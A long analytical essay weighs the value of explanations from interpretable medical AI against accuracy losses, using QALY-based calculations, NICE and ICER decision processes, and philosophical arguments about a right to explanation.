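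Results from smaller experiments are also mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), by Chanda and colleagues, 76 dermatologists did slightly better on average with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone, but 20 of them did worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which an AI's reading of brain scans helped 35 neurosurgeons, but its heat maps gave them no further benefit. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 questions with a language model that cited passages they could check. Their accuracy rose, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong.

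| Who decided | Gain over no AI, prediction or diagnosis only (points) | Gain over no AI, with explanation (points) | Effect of the explanation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 623 lay people | 4.8 | 7.7 | +2.9 | No |
| 153 primary care doctors | 25.8 | 17.7 | −8.1 | No |
| 101 radiologists | 5.0 | 12.2 | +7.2 | Yes |
| 76 dermatologists | – | – | +2.8 | Yes |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 5.2 | 6.0 | +0.8 | No |

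In the screening example, the interpretable model finds 80% of cases and the opaque one 85%. An effect of seven or eight points could eliminate that gap or more than double it, depending on its direction. So a hospital can't assume that an explanation's instrumental value is positive, and should measure it with its own doctors. The published evidence can't answer the question, since the review of medical imaging rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, only 11 of 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence.

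These experiments added explanations to an AI's output; none compared an interpretable model with an opaque one. A hospital can add explanations to an opaque model's output too, so any benefit the experiments found is not a reason to give up the opaque model.

### Accuracy against interpretability

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for simpler models, without good evidence of a compensating benefit, is "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote this in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* and reply that a model helps patients only if doctors use it well, so an automatic preference for the most accurate black box could be lethal too.

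Their main evidence is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Earlier research found it most often among experts, among people who had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and where the algorithm seemed opaque. Doctors also use AI in different ways. Some pathologists in one study wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine, so they didn't need it to be very accurate.

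London disagrees with Hatherley and colleagues less than their language suggests. London would accept a less accurate model given firm evidence that patients gain enough in other ways, and Hatherley and colleagues claim only that patients sometimes do. They disagree mostly about how doctors behave, which a trial could settle for any particular pair of models. In the screening example, the trial would test whether doctors dismiss at least one in seventeen of the opaque model's correct alerts.

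Hatherley and colleagues also argue that doctors' preference for interpretable models gives developers a reason to build them, even if the preference is a prejudice, because doctors won't use tools they dislike. This suggests the gap will be smaller in practice, but it doesn't show that interpretability is the cheapest remedy. If training doctors to use the opaque model cost £200,000 a year and ended the problem, it would be better value than giving up health valued at £1.2 million.

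Lim and colleagues describe a benefit of explanations that most trials would miss. A doctor who can see why a model recommends a treatment may learn something that helps later patients, including some whom the model never assesses. For example, the doctor may learn that a patient's ethnicity is linked to a genetic risk the doctor had overlooked. Lim and colleagues cite a model of outcomes after cardiac arrest that drew attention to creatinine, a substance in the blood, and led researchers to include it in a new score for choosing patients for treatment. This benefit is instrumental, but an analyst could add it to the results of a one-year trial without counting it twice. Lim and colleagues stress that it gives hospitals a reason to prefer transparent models, but that gains in accuracy may outweigh this reason.

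### The charge of a double standard

Critics of explicability say that medicine already relies on many things nobody can explain. Hatherley and colleagues cite the standard examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, whose mood-stabilising mechanism is still uncertain. The cardiologist Eric Topol makes the same point about electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. Doctors' own reasoning is hard to inspect too. Zerilli and colleagues argue that people are often wrong about why they decided something and invent reasons afterwards.

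Hatherley and colleagues accept this as a powerful objection to banning opaque models altogether. But it isn't an objection to preferring an interpretable model where interpretability has advantages. A doctor with two equally effective drugs could likewise reasonably choose the one whose mechanism is known.

The comparison with drugs also gives opaque AI less support than its defenders want. Doctors accept drugs they can't explain, such as lithium, because trials have shown that patients who take them get better. Hatherley and colleagues note that even the most accurate medical AI has little evidence of this kind. An opaque model that had improved patients' health in a trial would deserve the same acceptance, but one that had only scored well on stored records would be more like a drug that had worked only in the laboratory.

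A doctor's stated reasons may be partly invented, but a patient can question them, disagree and ask for a second opinion. When an opaque model estimates a 9% risk, the patient and doctor can still discuss whether that risk justifies a biopsy, but not how the model arrived at it. Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that this discussion is enough, and that neither shared decision-making nor accountability requires an explanation of the model.

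Analysts can still use the charge to check for consistency. A health service that values explanations should value them whether they come from a doctor or a model. If it wouldn't pay £12 per person for longer appointments in which doctors explain their decisions, it needs a special reason to give up £12 worth of health per person for an interpretable model.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

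Some philosophers think that institutions owe people explanations, and that we therefore shouldn't ask what an explanation is worth. Vredenburgh makes the most developed case in *The Right to Explanation*. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C., began using in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why.

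Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on people's ability to tell decision-makers about their interests, plan around the rules and challenge mistakes, which she calls informed self-advocacy. The interest in self-advocacy is strong where an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. People can decline a screening invitation, but most can't do without a health service, so her argument probably covers screening. It also covers bureaucracies run entirely by people, which protects her from the charge of holding AI to a stricter standard than people.

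She argues that it isn't enough to have evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant, heard from a friend that he had scored "red" on employers' personality tests. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father who could do this, and without the reasons behind the test they wouldn't know there was anything to challenge.

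For a right to exist, Vredenburgh also requires the burden it imposes to be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject that burden. She therefore asks for much less than an interpretable model. An institution can use a complex algorithm to make decisions and explain them with simpler rules that roughly describe how the algorithm works, along with the reasons for using those rules. Experts would help people understand these explanations free of charge. In the screening example, this would take staff time but lose no QALYs.

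But she also requires explanations to be true, and a simple rule may not provide a true explanation in the cases where the opaque model is most valuable. The interpretable score would miss at least fifty of the people the model identifies, and a rule as simple as that score probably couldn't explain why the model picked them. These people could still be told why the decision is appropriate, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation. Hatherley and colleagues also criticise work on explainable AI for neglecting justification. The programme could tell a woman that about 90 of every 1,000 past patients with her score had the disease. That justifies the referral, and it requires only published test results, not an interpretable model.

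Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject the right in most cases, arguing that an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way of getting what supporters of the right want. They think cases where only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified are too rare to support a right. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for comparable parts of science policy. Few people could follow the calculations behind a vaccination schedule, for instance, and hardly anyone claims a right to have them explained.

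Writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, Cordasco and Véliz argue that an explanation helps people defend their interests only if it is true and someone else can check it. When nobody can list the right criteria in advance, as in much expert judgement, they argue that insisting on such explanations makes decisions worse, whether people or machines make them. They conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify one in particular cases.

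Robbins goes further and argues that a principle of explicability makes AI redundant, because an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that person could write ordinary software instead. This seems too strong. The researchers who found that an X-ray model was relying on the word "portable" could see that this was a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones.

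Even if critics are correct that people have no right to an explanation, they haven't shown that explanations are worth nothing. Patients have no general right to a single room, but many would give something up to have one. If people do have a right to an explanation, Vredenburgh's test still requires someone to work out what must be given up to provide one.

The critics are more persuasive about an explanation's instrumental value. If an explanation matters because it exposes errors, a hospital can compare it with audits, second readers or a better model, and choose whichever finds the most errors for the money. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) would judge research on how AI models work by a similar standard, the decisions it makes possible. By that standard, an explanation is useful only if it changes a decision.

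Sarid and Ben-Zvi, however, argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting them as agents. If so, a refusal with reasons treats a person better than the same refusal without them, and no audit can replace the reasons. They write about government agencies, but the argument applies equally to hospitals.

This kind of respect probably depends on the explanation being accurate. The lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment who accepted a fluent but wrong explanation of a mole may have felt better informed, but they were in a worse position to decide for themselves. A programme that adds a persuasive but unreliable explanation to an opaque model shouldn't also claim the non-instrumental value of explanation.

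### The value that is left

Suppose two screening programmes each find 850 people with the disease, raise the same number of false alarms and cause the same amount of worry. Both publish their test results and name a consultant who answers for mistakes. Only one lets each person follow the calculation behind her own result. Whatever people would give up to be in that programme is the value of the explanation, which still has to be estimated.

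For the interpretable model to be the better choice in the original example, the explanation has to be worth an average of at least £12 per person screened, or £6 if the trial with doctors halves the gap. Not everyone will want to see the calculation. If only one person in ten does, those people have to value it at £120 each to reach the £12 average.

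## Adding process values to the health calculation

An analyst can build the value of an explanation into the QALY's quality weight, use it to multiply the QALYs gained, or give it a score and add that to a score for health. Each approach sets an exchange rate between explanations and health, and that rate needs a defensible source.

### Explanations inside the QALY

Economists use the term process utility for the value people place on how they receive care, apart from its results. *Economic evaluation of process utility* gives the example of a coronary artery that has narrowed again after treatment. If tablets worked as well as an operation to implant a stent, a standard calculation would give both the same QALYs, even if patients preferred the tablets.

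Process utility can enter the calculation as a second weight:

QALYs = years × (health weight + process weight)

In the screening example, let v be the QALYs that an explanation adds for the average person, which is the process weight multiplied by how long the effect lasts. The interpretable model then produces 400 + 100,000v QALYs a year and the opaque one produces 440, so the totals are equal when v is 0.0004.

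Early evidence that process utility exists was mixed. Donaldson and Shackley (1997), in *Does "process utility" exist?*, asked patients waiting for gallbladder surgery how much they would pay to have the keyhole operation instead of the conventional one. They told one randomly chosen group only how the results differed, and told the other how the operations differed as well. The extra information did not raise the amount patients would pay. Donaldson and Shackley did not conclude from this that there is no process utility, because process and outcome are hard to separate and their design had weaknesses. Patients on a waiting list may also have already known what each operation involved.

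Other researchers did find process utility, and at least fifteen studies published between 1996 and 2012 measured it on the QALY scale. Their estimates ranged from 0.0005 to 0.031 for screening and tests, and from 0.02 to 0.27 for different ways of delivering a drug.

The 0.0005 comes from *HPV triage testing or repeat Pap smear* (Howard, Salkeld and colleagues, 2008). Women compared having a second smear after a slightly abnormal cervical smear with having an immediate test for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The study used a standard gamble, which finds the risk of a much worse outcome, ultimately death, that someone would accept to avoid an experience. When the abnormality cleared up by itself, the average weight was 0.9972 for the second smear and 0.9967 for the HPV test.

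If that difference lasted a year, it would be worth 0.0005 QALYs, slightly more than the screening example needs. But the 95% confidence interval around each figure extends about 0.001 either way. Across 100,000 people, 0.001 is 100 QALYs, two and a half times the performance gap. Comparing each woman's two answers might give a more precise difference, but probably not enough to separate 0.0003 from 0.0005. When the follow-up led to a biopsy and treatment, the difference between the two approaches was 0.03, sixty times as large, and the intervals still overlapped.

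For a woman who can expect 20 more QALYs, losing 0.0004 QALYs is equivalent to a 1 in 50,000 chance of immediate death. The explanation is worth that loss only if she would accept such a risk to get it. If she would accept at most 1 in 100,000, the opaque model is better. Few people could say confidently whether they would accept the higher risk or only the lower one.

### Dignity in the ASCOT measure

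English social care already has a measure that scores how people are treated. The Adult Social Care Outcome Toolkit (ASCOT) covers eight aspects of life, including safety, food, social contact and control over daily life. Its developers added dignity to reflect how people are affected by the way services help them, according to *Measuring outcomes of social care*.

Netten, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Outcomes of social care for adults*, worked out the measure's weights in two stages. The first was best–worst scaling. Interviewers described an imaginary life using one statement from each of the eight aspects, and people picked the best and worst statements, then the next best and next worst. A statistical model of the choices of about 1,000 members of the public gave each statement a coefficient. Netten and colleagues rescaled the coefficients so that having no control over daily life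 scored 0 and having as much as one wants scored 1. The best dignity statement had a coefficient of 4.96, against 5.86 for full control, so its weight is 0.847.

These weights rank lives but don't relate them to death, as a QALY must. Netten and colleagues therefore used a time trade-off, in which people chose between ten years in a described state and a shorter time with all their needs met. Someone who thinks six ideal years are as good as ten years in the state gives it 0.6. They fitted a line to the answers of 117 people about 64 states:

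social care QALY weight = 0.203 × (sum of the eight weights) − 0.466

The formula turns the dignity weights into losses per year:

| "The way I'm helped and treated…" | Weight | Social care QALYs lost per year, compared with the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| makes me think and feel better about myself | 0.847 | – |
| does not affect how I think or feel about myself | 0.637 | 0.043 |
| sometimes undermines it | 0.295 | 0.112 |
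| completely undermines it | 0.263 | 0.119 |

Dropping from the best level of dignity to the worst loses 0.584 points, and nearly all of that loss has occurred by the level where treatment "sometimes" undermines people. Dignity is worth more than a clean home but less than any of the other six aspects. Control over daily life is worth a full point.

If an explanation moves someone from the second answer to the first, the effect would have to last about three and a half days to be worth 0.0004 QALYs. If it lasted only one day, the improvement would need a weight of 0.146, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst answers on dignity. Under the ASCOT weights, 0.0004 therefore seems possible for someone who keeps thinking about the result, but unlikely for someone who reads the letter and forgets about it.

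ASCOT doesn't measure explanations. It asks about the help people receive in their daily lives, so a woman given no explanation of her screening result might well answer that it didn't affect how she felt about herself. Netten and colleagues caution that researchers still have to establish how far social care QALYs can be used alongside health QALYs. On both scales 0 means being dead, but 1 means ideal social care on ASCOT and perfect health on the health scale. The worst possible life scores −0.17 on ASCOT, compared with −0.54 in an earlier set of EQ-5D values, so a tenth of a point may not mean the same thing on each. In a separate survey, people using care services put a lower value on dignity if they already had enough of it. If the same is true of explanations, people in a programme that has always given them would value them less than people in one that never has.

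### Adding a question to a health measure

Researchers can avoid the second scale by adding a process question to a health questionnaire. Brennan, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating process utility into cost-effectiveness analysis*, did this for an English trial of women with pelvic floor problems. One group had an online questionnaire and a telephone consultation, and the other had a normal appointment. The telephone group rated communication with the clinician more highly. But on the SF-6D, a health measure that covers areas such as pain, vitality and mental health, they gained 0.003 fewer QALYs per patient, at an extra cost of £15. The telephone service had a 35% chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY.

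Brennan and colleagues then asked 260 members of the public to rate descriptions of health on a scale from worst to best imaginable. Half saw the standard descriptions, and half saw versions with an extra line about how good the communication with the doctor had been. With the values from that line included, the telephone service produced a gain of 0.0026 QALYs instead of a loss, its extra cost was £4, and its chance of being cost-effective rose to about 60%.

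Part of that reversal comes from the way Brennan and colleagues estimated missing data. Among the 53 women with complete records, the extra line reduced the loss from 0.0097 to 0.0070 QALYs but did not turn it into a gain. The ratings were also inconsistent. With five levels of communication, worse levels did not always get lower values, and they did so consistently only after the researchers merged the five levels into three. Even so, the extra line was worth about 0.0027 QALYs per patient, nearly seven times the 0.0004 that the explanation needs to be worth. A conversation with a doctor about a distressing condition probably matters more than the reasons behind a screening result, but the comparison shows that 0.0004 is not absurdly large.

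### Small values and large populations

The result depends on the fourth decimal place of v. If v is 0.0003, the opaque model has the higher total by 10 QALYs a year, and if v is 0.0005, the interpretable model does. A larger survey would reduce random error, but not a bias that affects everyone's answers. If people overvalue explained care by 0.0002 simply because the survey has drawn their attention to explanations, the calculation overstates the interpretable model's benefit by 20 QALYs a year.

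Some people will object to weighing large losses for fifty people against the sum of tiny gains for 100,000. This objection is not specific to explanations, since a health service already adds up small health gains, for instance when a drug spares many people a mild side effect. But it is stronger here, because many of the 100,000 will never look at the explanation.

An analyst who counts explanations also has to count other process effects of a similar size. A shorter wait for results or a kinder letter might easily be worth 0.0004 QALYs, and adding only the effect that favours the interpretable model would bias the result. The analyst also has to count the process value of the care that the NHS gives up to pay for screening, because that care would have brought some patients reassurance or dignity. This doesn't affect the choice between two models that cost the same, but it matters in the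 comparison with usual care, where counting process utility only for the new programme would make it look better than it is.

### Multiplying the health gain

NICE already gives some health gains extra weight for reasons other than their size. Since 2022, it has done this for treatments of conditions that take away much of patients' future health. *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) sets out the calculation, and the version updated in September 2026 keeps the same weights. The analyst estimates Qc, the QALYs that patients can expect over the rest of their lives under current care, and Qh, the QALYs that people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect. Both estimates discount future years at 3.5%.

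absolute shortfall = Qh − Qc

proportional shortfall = (Qh − Qc) / Qh

| Weight on QALYs gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. Suppose patients can expect 2 QALYs and their healthy contemporaries 16. The absolute shortfall is 14 and the proportional shortfall is 0.875, so the weight is 1.2, and a treatment that adds 1.5 QALYs counts as adding 1.8. Weighting has the same effect as raising the threshold. At a threshold of £35,000 per QALY, a weight of 1.2 allows NICE to pay up to £42,000 for an unweighted QALY, and a weight of 1.7 allows up to £59,500.

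Severity is the only consideration in NICE's manual that has a numerical weight of this kind. The weight does "not normally" apply to diagnostics, so it wouldn't usually help either screening model. It is relevant here as a precedent, because an explicability weight would also need a number and the severity weights show how NICE set one.

From 2009, NICE gave a weight of about 1.7 to treatments that added at least three months of life for patients with less than two years to live. When it replaced that rule, it wanted the change to cost the NHS nothing overall. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues explain in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* that NICE calculated the shortfalls for 364 past decisions, then chose cut-offs and weights that kept the average weight per decision about the same as before. The new weights would have averaged 1.116 over a larger set of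 464 past decisions. They averaged 1.125 in the 91 decisions studied under the new rule, of which 59 had a weight of 1, 22 had 1.2 and 10 had 1.7. These averages treat every decision as costing the same, whether a drug is for a few hundred patients or many thousands.

So NICE's figures mainly preserve the cost of an earlier rule that lacked firm support. OHE, a British health economics research organisation, notes that UK studies of public preferences typically found no evidence for a premium on treatment at the end of life. NICE says there is evidence that people highly value health gains in the most severe diseases, but that it needs more research on how much extra weight they want those gains to have. A public dialogue that NICE ran recommended a survey to test whether the weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2025) said that work was still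 in progress.

The cut-offs also affect which treatments get extra weight. Among the pre-2022 decisions that Wailoo and colleagues examined, the absolute shortfall exceeded 18 only where patients were under 20 at the start of treatment, whereas the old rule had applied almost entirely to people over 40. One lung cancer treatment that would probably have qualified under the old rule got no extra weight under the new one, because its proportional shortfall was just under 0.85. An explicability weight would create similar borderline cases. For example, someone would have to decide whether a model qualified if a person could check its arithmetic but not how it chose the past cases it used.

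### What an explicability weight would do

With a weight w on QALYs gained through an interpretable model, the programme would choose that model if:

w × interpretable model's gain > opaque model's gain

A weight of 1.10 makes the two models tie, because 1.10 × 400 is 440. In general, a weight of w accepts the loss of up to 1 − 1/w of the opaque model's gain:

| Weight | Largest share of the gain given up | QALYs per year in the example | People with undetected disease, compared with the opaque model |
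|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | One eleventh | 40 | 50 |
| 1.2 | One sixth | 73 | 92 |
| 1.7 | About two fifths | 181 | 226 |

Borrowing even NICE's smaller severity weight would therefore accept a gap almost twice as large as the one in the example.

A multiplier has the advantage that nobody has to estimate 0.0004 of anything. But the value it gives to an explanation depends on how much health the programme produces. Suppose the weight is 1.2 and the interpretable model finds 500 extra people, as before, but the benefit of finding each one varies with the disease:

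| QALYs per person found | Health gain | Bonus for explicability | Bonus per person screened, at £30,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | £6 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 80 | £24 |
| 2.0 | 1,000 | 200 | £60 |

The 100,000 people receive the same explanation in each row. A woman probably does care more about the reasons for a cancer result than for a minor one, so a defender of the multiplier could argue that reasons matter more when the stakes are higher. But the health gain is a poor measure of those stakes, because it also depends on what the programme replaces. If usual care found 600 cases instead of 300, the interpretable model would add 160 QALYs and the opaque one 200. The gap would still be 40 QALYs and the disease just as serious, but the weight needed for a tie would rise from 1.10 to 1.25. A weight of 1.2 would then favour the opaque model instead of the interpretable one.

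The comparison with severity also fails. A severity weight reflects the view that an extra year of health is worth more when it goes to someone who would otherwise have very little. A year of health gained through an interpretable model isn't worth more to the person who gains it. Most people who receive the explanation gain no health, so a multiplier on health gains leaves them out. *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* finds utilitarian, prioritarian and egalitarian commitments (to total health, the worst off and equality) in NICE's account of fairness, and these already conflict in places. An explicability weight would fit none of them, because it concerns how people receive care rather than who benefits from it.

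A fixed bonus per person screened would avoid most of these problems, but it is the same as adding v to the QALY, and someone would have to estimate v.

### Scoring and adding

Multi-criteria decision analysis leaves the QALY as it is and gives each option a score on several criteria. The total is a weighted sum:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a score, usually from 0 to 100, and the weights w add up to 1. A panel might judge the screening models on health and intelligibility, with four times as much weight on health. It might give the opaque model 30 for intelligibility because the model comes with disclosure and a post hoc explanation.

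| Criterion | Weight | Interpretable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health gain (0 = usual care, 100 = the opaque model's gain) | 0.8 | 90.9 | 100 |
| Intelligibility | 0.2 | 80 | 30 |
| Total | 1 | 88.7 | 86.0 |

The interpretable model has the higher total, and the panel has also put a price on intelligibility, perhaps without noticing. The model's 50-point lead on intelligibility adds 10 points to its total. A 12.5-point increase in the health score would add the same, and on this scale that is 12.5% of 440, or 55 QALYs. The panel would therefore give up 55 QALYs a year, or £16.50 per person screened, for the more intelligible model.

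That price changes if someone redefines the health scale, even though the weights and the models stay the same:

| Meaning of 0 and 100 for health | Interpretable model | Opaque model | Implied price of the lead on intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care; the opaque model's gain | 88.7 | 86.0 | 55 QALYs |
| No cases found; all 1,000 found | 80.0 | 74.0 | 100 QALYs |
| The weaker model; the stronger model | 16.0 | 86.0 | 5 QALYs |

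All three scales are reasonable, so saying that health is "four times as important" as intelligibility means very little until the panel knows what the points stand for. Analysts can deal with this through swing weighting, in which the panel compares moving from 0 to 100 on one criterion with doing the same on another. With the last scale in the table, the panel would have to say how 40 QALYs a year compares with going from a wholly unintelligible model to a wholly intelligible one. This is the right comparison to make, but the scoring hasn't made it easier.

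Adding criteria can also bias the result by counting the same advantage more than once. If the panel adds "doctors' trust" and "patients' confidence" to intelligibility, the interpretable model may score well on all three because it is easy to understand.

The most serious weakness is that a total score doesn't show what the money would have done elsewhere. Suppose the hospital could raise the interpretable model's intelligibility from 80 to 100 by paying £3 million a year for staff to talk people through their results. The total would rise by 4 points, so the scoring favours the service. At £30,000 per QALY, the same money would produce 100 QALYs for other patients, worth 18 points on the worked example's scale. Adding cost as another criterion helps only if its weight matches the £30,000 threshold, and a panel that chooses a 10% weight because it sounds moderate has no reason to expect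 that it will.

Some bodies judge combinations of ratings instead of using a weighted sum. *Development and implementation of a value framework* (Alcaraz, Argento and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that a research institute in Buenos Aires uses to advise Argentine health funders. Staff rate a technology on the quality of the evidence, its net benefit and its economic impact. Nine senior researchers had already agreed, over two rounds, on a recommendation for every possible combination of ratings, choosing from five options that range from fully in favour of coverage to strongly against. A poor rating on one criterion can therefore count for more in some combinations than in others, which a weighted sum doesn't allow.

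The economic rating includes a limit on the cost per QALY, equal to Argentina's annual output per person, or twice that for rare diseases. In principle this accounts for opportunity cost, but the rating was "uncertain" in nearly all the common combinations that Alcaraz and colleagues report, so it can have done little to distinguish between technologies. Of 375 recommendations between 2017 and 2022, three were fully favourable.

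The institute considered making equity a criterion but decided against it because it was hard to apply and there was too little data. Instead, staff can move a recommendation up or down by one level after discussion. Explicability would present the same difficulties, and a team could treat it the same way. But a one-level move has no fixed value in health. It could offset a small loss of benefit in one case and a large one in another, and the team would not have to say how many QALYs it was giving up.

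## Committee judgement in health technology assessment

NICE's committees routinely do on a larger scale what staff at the Argentine institute do when they move a recommendation up or down a level after discussion. A committee leaves most non-outcome values out of the calculation and weighs them in discussion, alongside the cost per QALY. It therefore doesn't have to produce an estimate such as 0.0004 QALYs or choose a weight. But people who read the decision may struggle to tell how much health the committee gave up for these values, or whether another committee would have given up the same amount.

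### How a NICE committee decides

NICE chooses which outcomes to consider before anyone gathers the evidence. For a device or AI tool, these can include the value of information that relieves patients' anxiety or helps them plan, even if researchers can describe that value only in words. An explanation of a screening result would qualify. If nobody proposes including the explanation's value at this stage, the committee will probably hear about it only if a patient or expert mentions it.

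An external assessment group, usually a university team, reviews the research and builds an economic model. Companies answer NICE's requests for evidence, and clinicians, patients and charities give their views. If the model leaves out an effect of the technology, the group should point this out and, where possible, report the effect in its own units. The committee then considers how large the missing effect might be and how it would change the cost per QALY.

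The cost per QALY comes first, and it determines how much room there is for anything else:

| Cost per QALY, HealthTech programme | Cost per QALY, technology appraisals | What the committee does |
|---|---|---|
| Below £20,000 | Below £25,000 | Normally accepts the technology as good value |
| £20,000 to £30,000 | £25,000 to £35,000 | Weighs other factors, which need to be stronger as the cost rises |
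| Above £30,000 | Above £35,000 | Needs a stronger case still |

The other factors are how certain the estimate is, any effect on health inequalities, and "uncaptured benefits and non-health factors", which would include explicability. Neither manual lists explicability, but NICE gives patient convenience as an example of what an appraisal committee may consider, so a patient's wish for reasons would fit too.

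These rules can help an expensive interpretable model more than they can hurt a cheap opaque one. The opaque screening model costs about £18,200 per QALY compared with usual care, which is below both ranges. An appraisal committee that rejects a technology at that cost per QALY has to explain its doubts about the economic model or the certainty of the result. It could argue that opacity makes the result less certain, for example because nobody can tell whether the model will work in other hospitals. It would find it much harder to reject the model only because patients can't follow it.

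Suppose an interpretable model has no opaque rival on sale and costs £11 million a year more than usual care, or £27,500 per QALY. An appraisal committee could recommend it and cite explicability as one of its reasons. When a committee applies considerations from outside the QALY, NICE wants analysts to show the net health benefit at both £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. At £35,000 the NHS would gain a net 86 QALYs a year. At £25,000 it would lose 40, because the model produces 400 QALYs and the £11 million would have produced 440 elsewhere. If explicability was the deciding reason, the committee would have accepted the risk of that loss to get an interpretable model.

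The committee must then publish a written explanation covering the main evidence, the points of disagreement and the reasons for its decision. NICE also publishes the assessment report and its replies to comments on the draft, and organisations that took part can challenge the result. A committee that goes beyond the usual range because a technology reduces health inequalities must give its reasons and consider the health that other patients lose. But NICE doesn't require a committee to state how many QALYs it thought a non-health factor was worth.

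### Votes at an American institute

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an independent non-profit organisation in the United States, puts such judgements to a vote. It mainly assesses new drugs, and its conclusions are not binding, although insurers use them when they negotiate prices. Its panels of clinicians, researchers and patient advocates vote in public, first on whether the evidence shows that a treatment is better than the alternative. They then record how far they agree with statements about what ICER calls "benefits beyond health and special ethical priorities", such as the statement that the treatment would substantially improve carers' quality of life. Finally, they vote on whether the treatment's long-term value for money is low, intermediate or high.

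ICER publishes the count for each vote, which reveals disagreement that a written summary can hide. For example, the counts might show that nine of thirteen panel members agreed that an interpretable model would matter substantially to patients, and that seven then rated it as high value. But no rule links the two votes, so a member may agree strongly with the statement and still vote for low value. Nobody can work out from the totals how much health any member would trade for an explanation.

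Panels can also vote only on the statements ICER puts to them, and ICER decides which values to include. *Ethical Considerations in Health Technology Assessment for Precision Medicine* (Veskoukis, Stefanopoulos et al., 2026) reports that ICER acknowledged in 2023 that it needed to bring health equity into its methods.

### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed the main justification for this way of deciding in the late 1990s, and NICE has said that it relies on their work. They begin with the fact that reasonable people disagree about how to share out limited health care. Some would put the sickest patients first, for instance, while others would treat whoever stands to gain most. No agreed principle settles these disagreements, so Daniels and Sabin argue that people should look for a fair process, whose results they have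 reason to accept even when they would have chosen differently. They call this accountability for reasonableness, and it has four conditions:

- Decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Those reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs within a limited budget.
- People can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
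- Someone makes sure that decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

Critics object that a committee can meet all four conditions and still decide almost anything. One committee might choose the interpretable screening model because people have an interest in knowing the reasons for their results. Another might choose the opaque model because doctors would find the disease in fifty more people. Fair-minded people would accept both reasons as relevant, so if both committees publish their reasons and hear appeals, both decisions meet the conditions.

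Defenders reply that if reasonable people disagree, fair committees will sometimes disagree too. They add that the conditions still rule out many choices, such as choosing a model because its manufacturer lobbied hard or because one member distrusts computers. Published reasons also constrain later decisions, much as precedents do in law. Once the first committee has given up 40 QALYs a year for explanations, other patients can ask for the same.

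This reply works only if committees record what they gave up. If the first committee writes only that it took explicability into account, a later one could refuse to give up even four QALYs for an explanation, write the same sentence, and look consistent. NICE tells appraisal committees to apply their judgements about value for money consistently "as far as possible", but they can't do that for a value whose size nobody has written down. Committees could answer much of the objection by adding to the published discussion the number of QALYs that the preferred option loses compared with the best alternative. They could still choose either model, and others could hold them to their choice.

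### Explicability in the European HTA Core Model

A committee can also overlook a value altogether. The HTA Core Model, a checklist developed by EUnetHTA, the network of European HTA agencies, makes this less likely. It divides an assessment into nine domains, including safety, clinical effectiveness, economic evaluation and ethical analysis. Each domain contains topics, and each topic contains issues, each with a question for the assessor. The ethical domain has 20 issues under six topics: the balance of benefit and harm, autonomy, respect for persons, justice and equity, legislation, and ethical consequences.

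Under a European Union law that has applied since January 2025, member states assess the four clinical domains jointly. As Veskoukis and colleagues explain, the other five, including ethics, remain a national responsibility. Each country can therefore decide whether to ask about explanations.

Refolo, Raimondi and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, Legal, and Social Assessment of AI-Based Technologies for Prevention and Diagnosis*, proposed adding such a question. Their study, part of a European project on melanoma in children and young adults, covered both rare diseases and AI. They searched the medical database PubMed in December 2023 and found six relevant articles, four of them about AI. They listed the ethical, legal and social issues in these articles and removed any that the Core Model or an earlier study of childhood melanoma already covered. In January 2025 they discussed the list online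 for an hour with six specialists in this kind of assessment. The final list had 13 new issues, seven of them about AI.

For explicability, Refolo and colleagues ask how far the technology can provide "interpretable and understandable explanations of the reasoning behind its results", which they class as an ethical issue. They put accountability, the other half of explicability, among the legal issues, where the assessor asks whether it is clear who is responsible when the technology makes a mistake. Their social issues include whether patients will learn that AI is involved in their care.

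Refolo and colleagues accept that others might see explicability as part of the existing questions about benefit and risk. One of their six specialists suggested that the Core Model might already include some of the new issues. Refolo and colleagues would still rather raise such concerns openly than leave them implicit.

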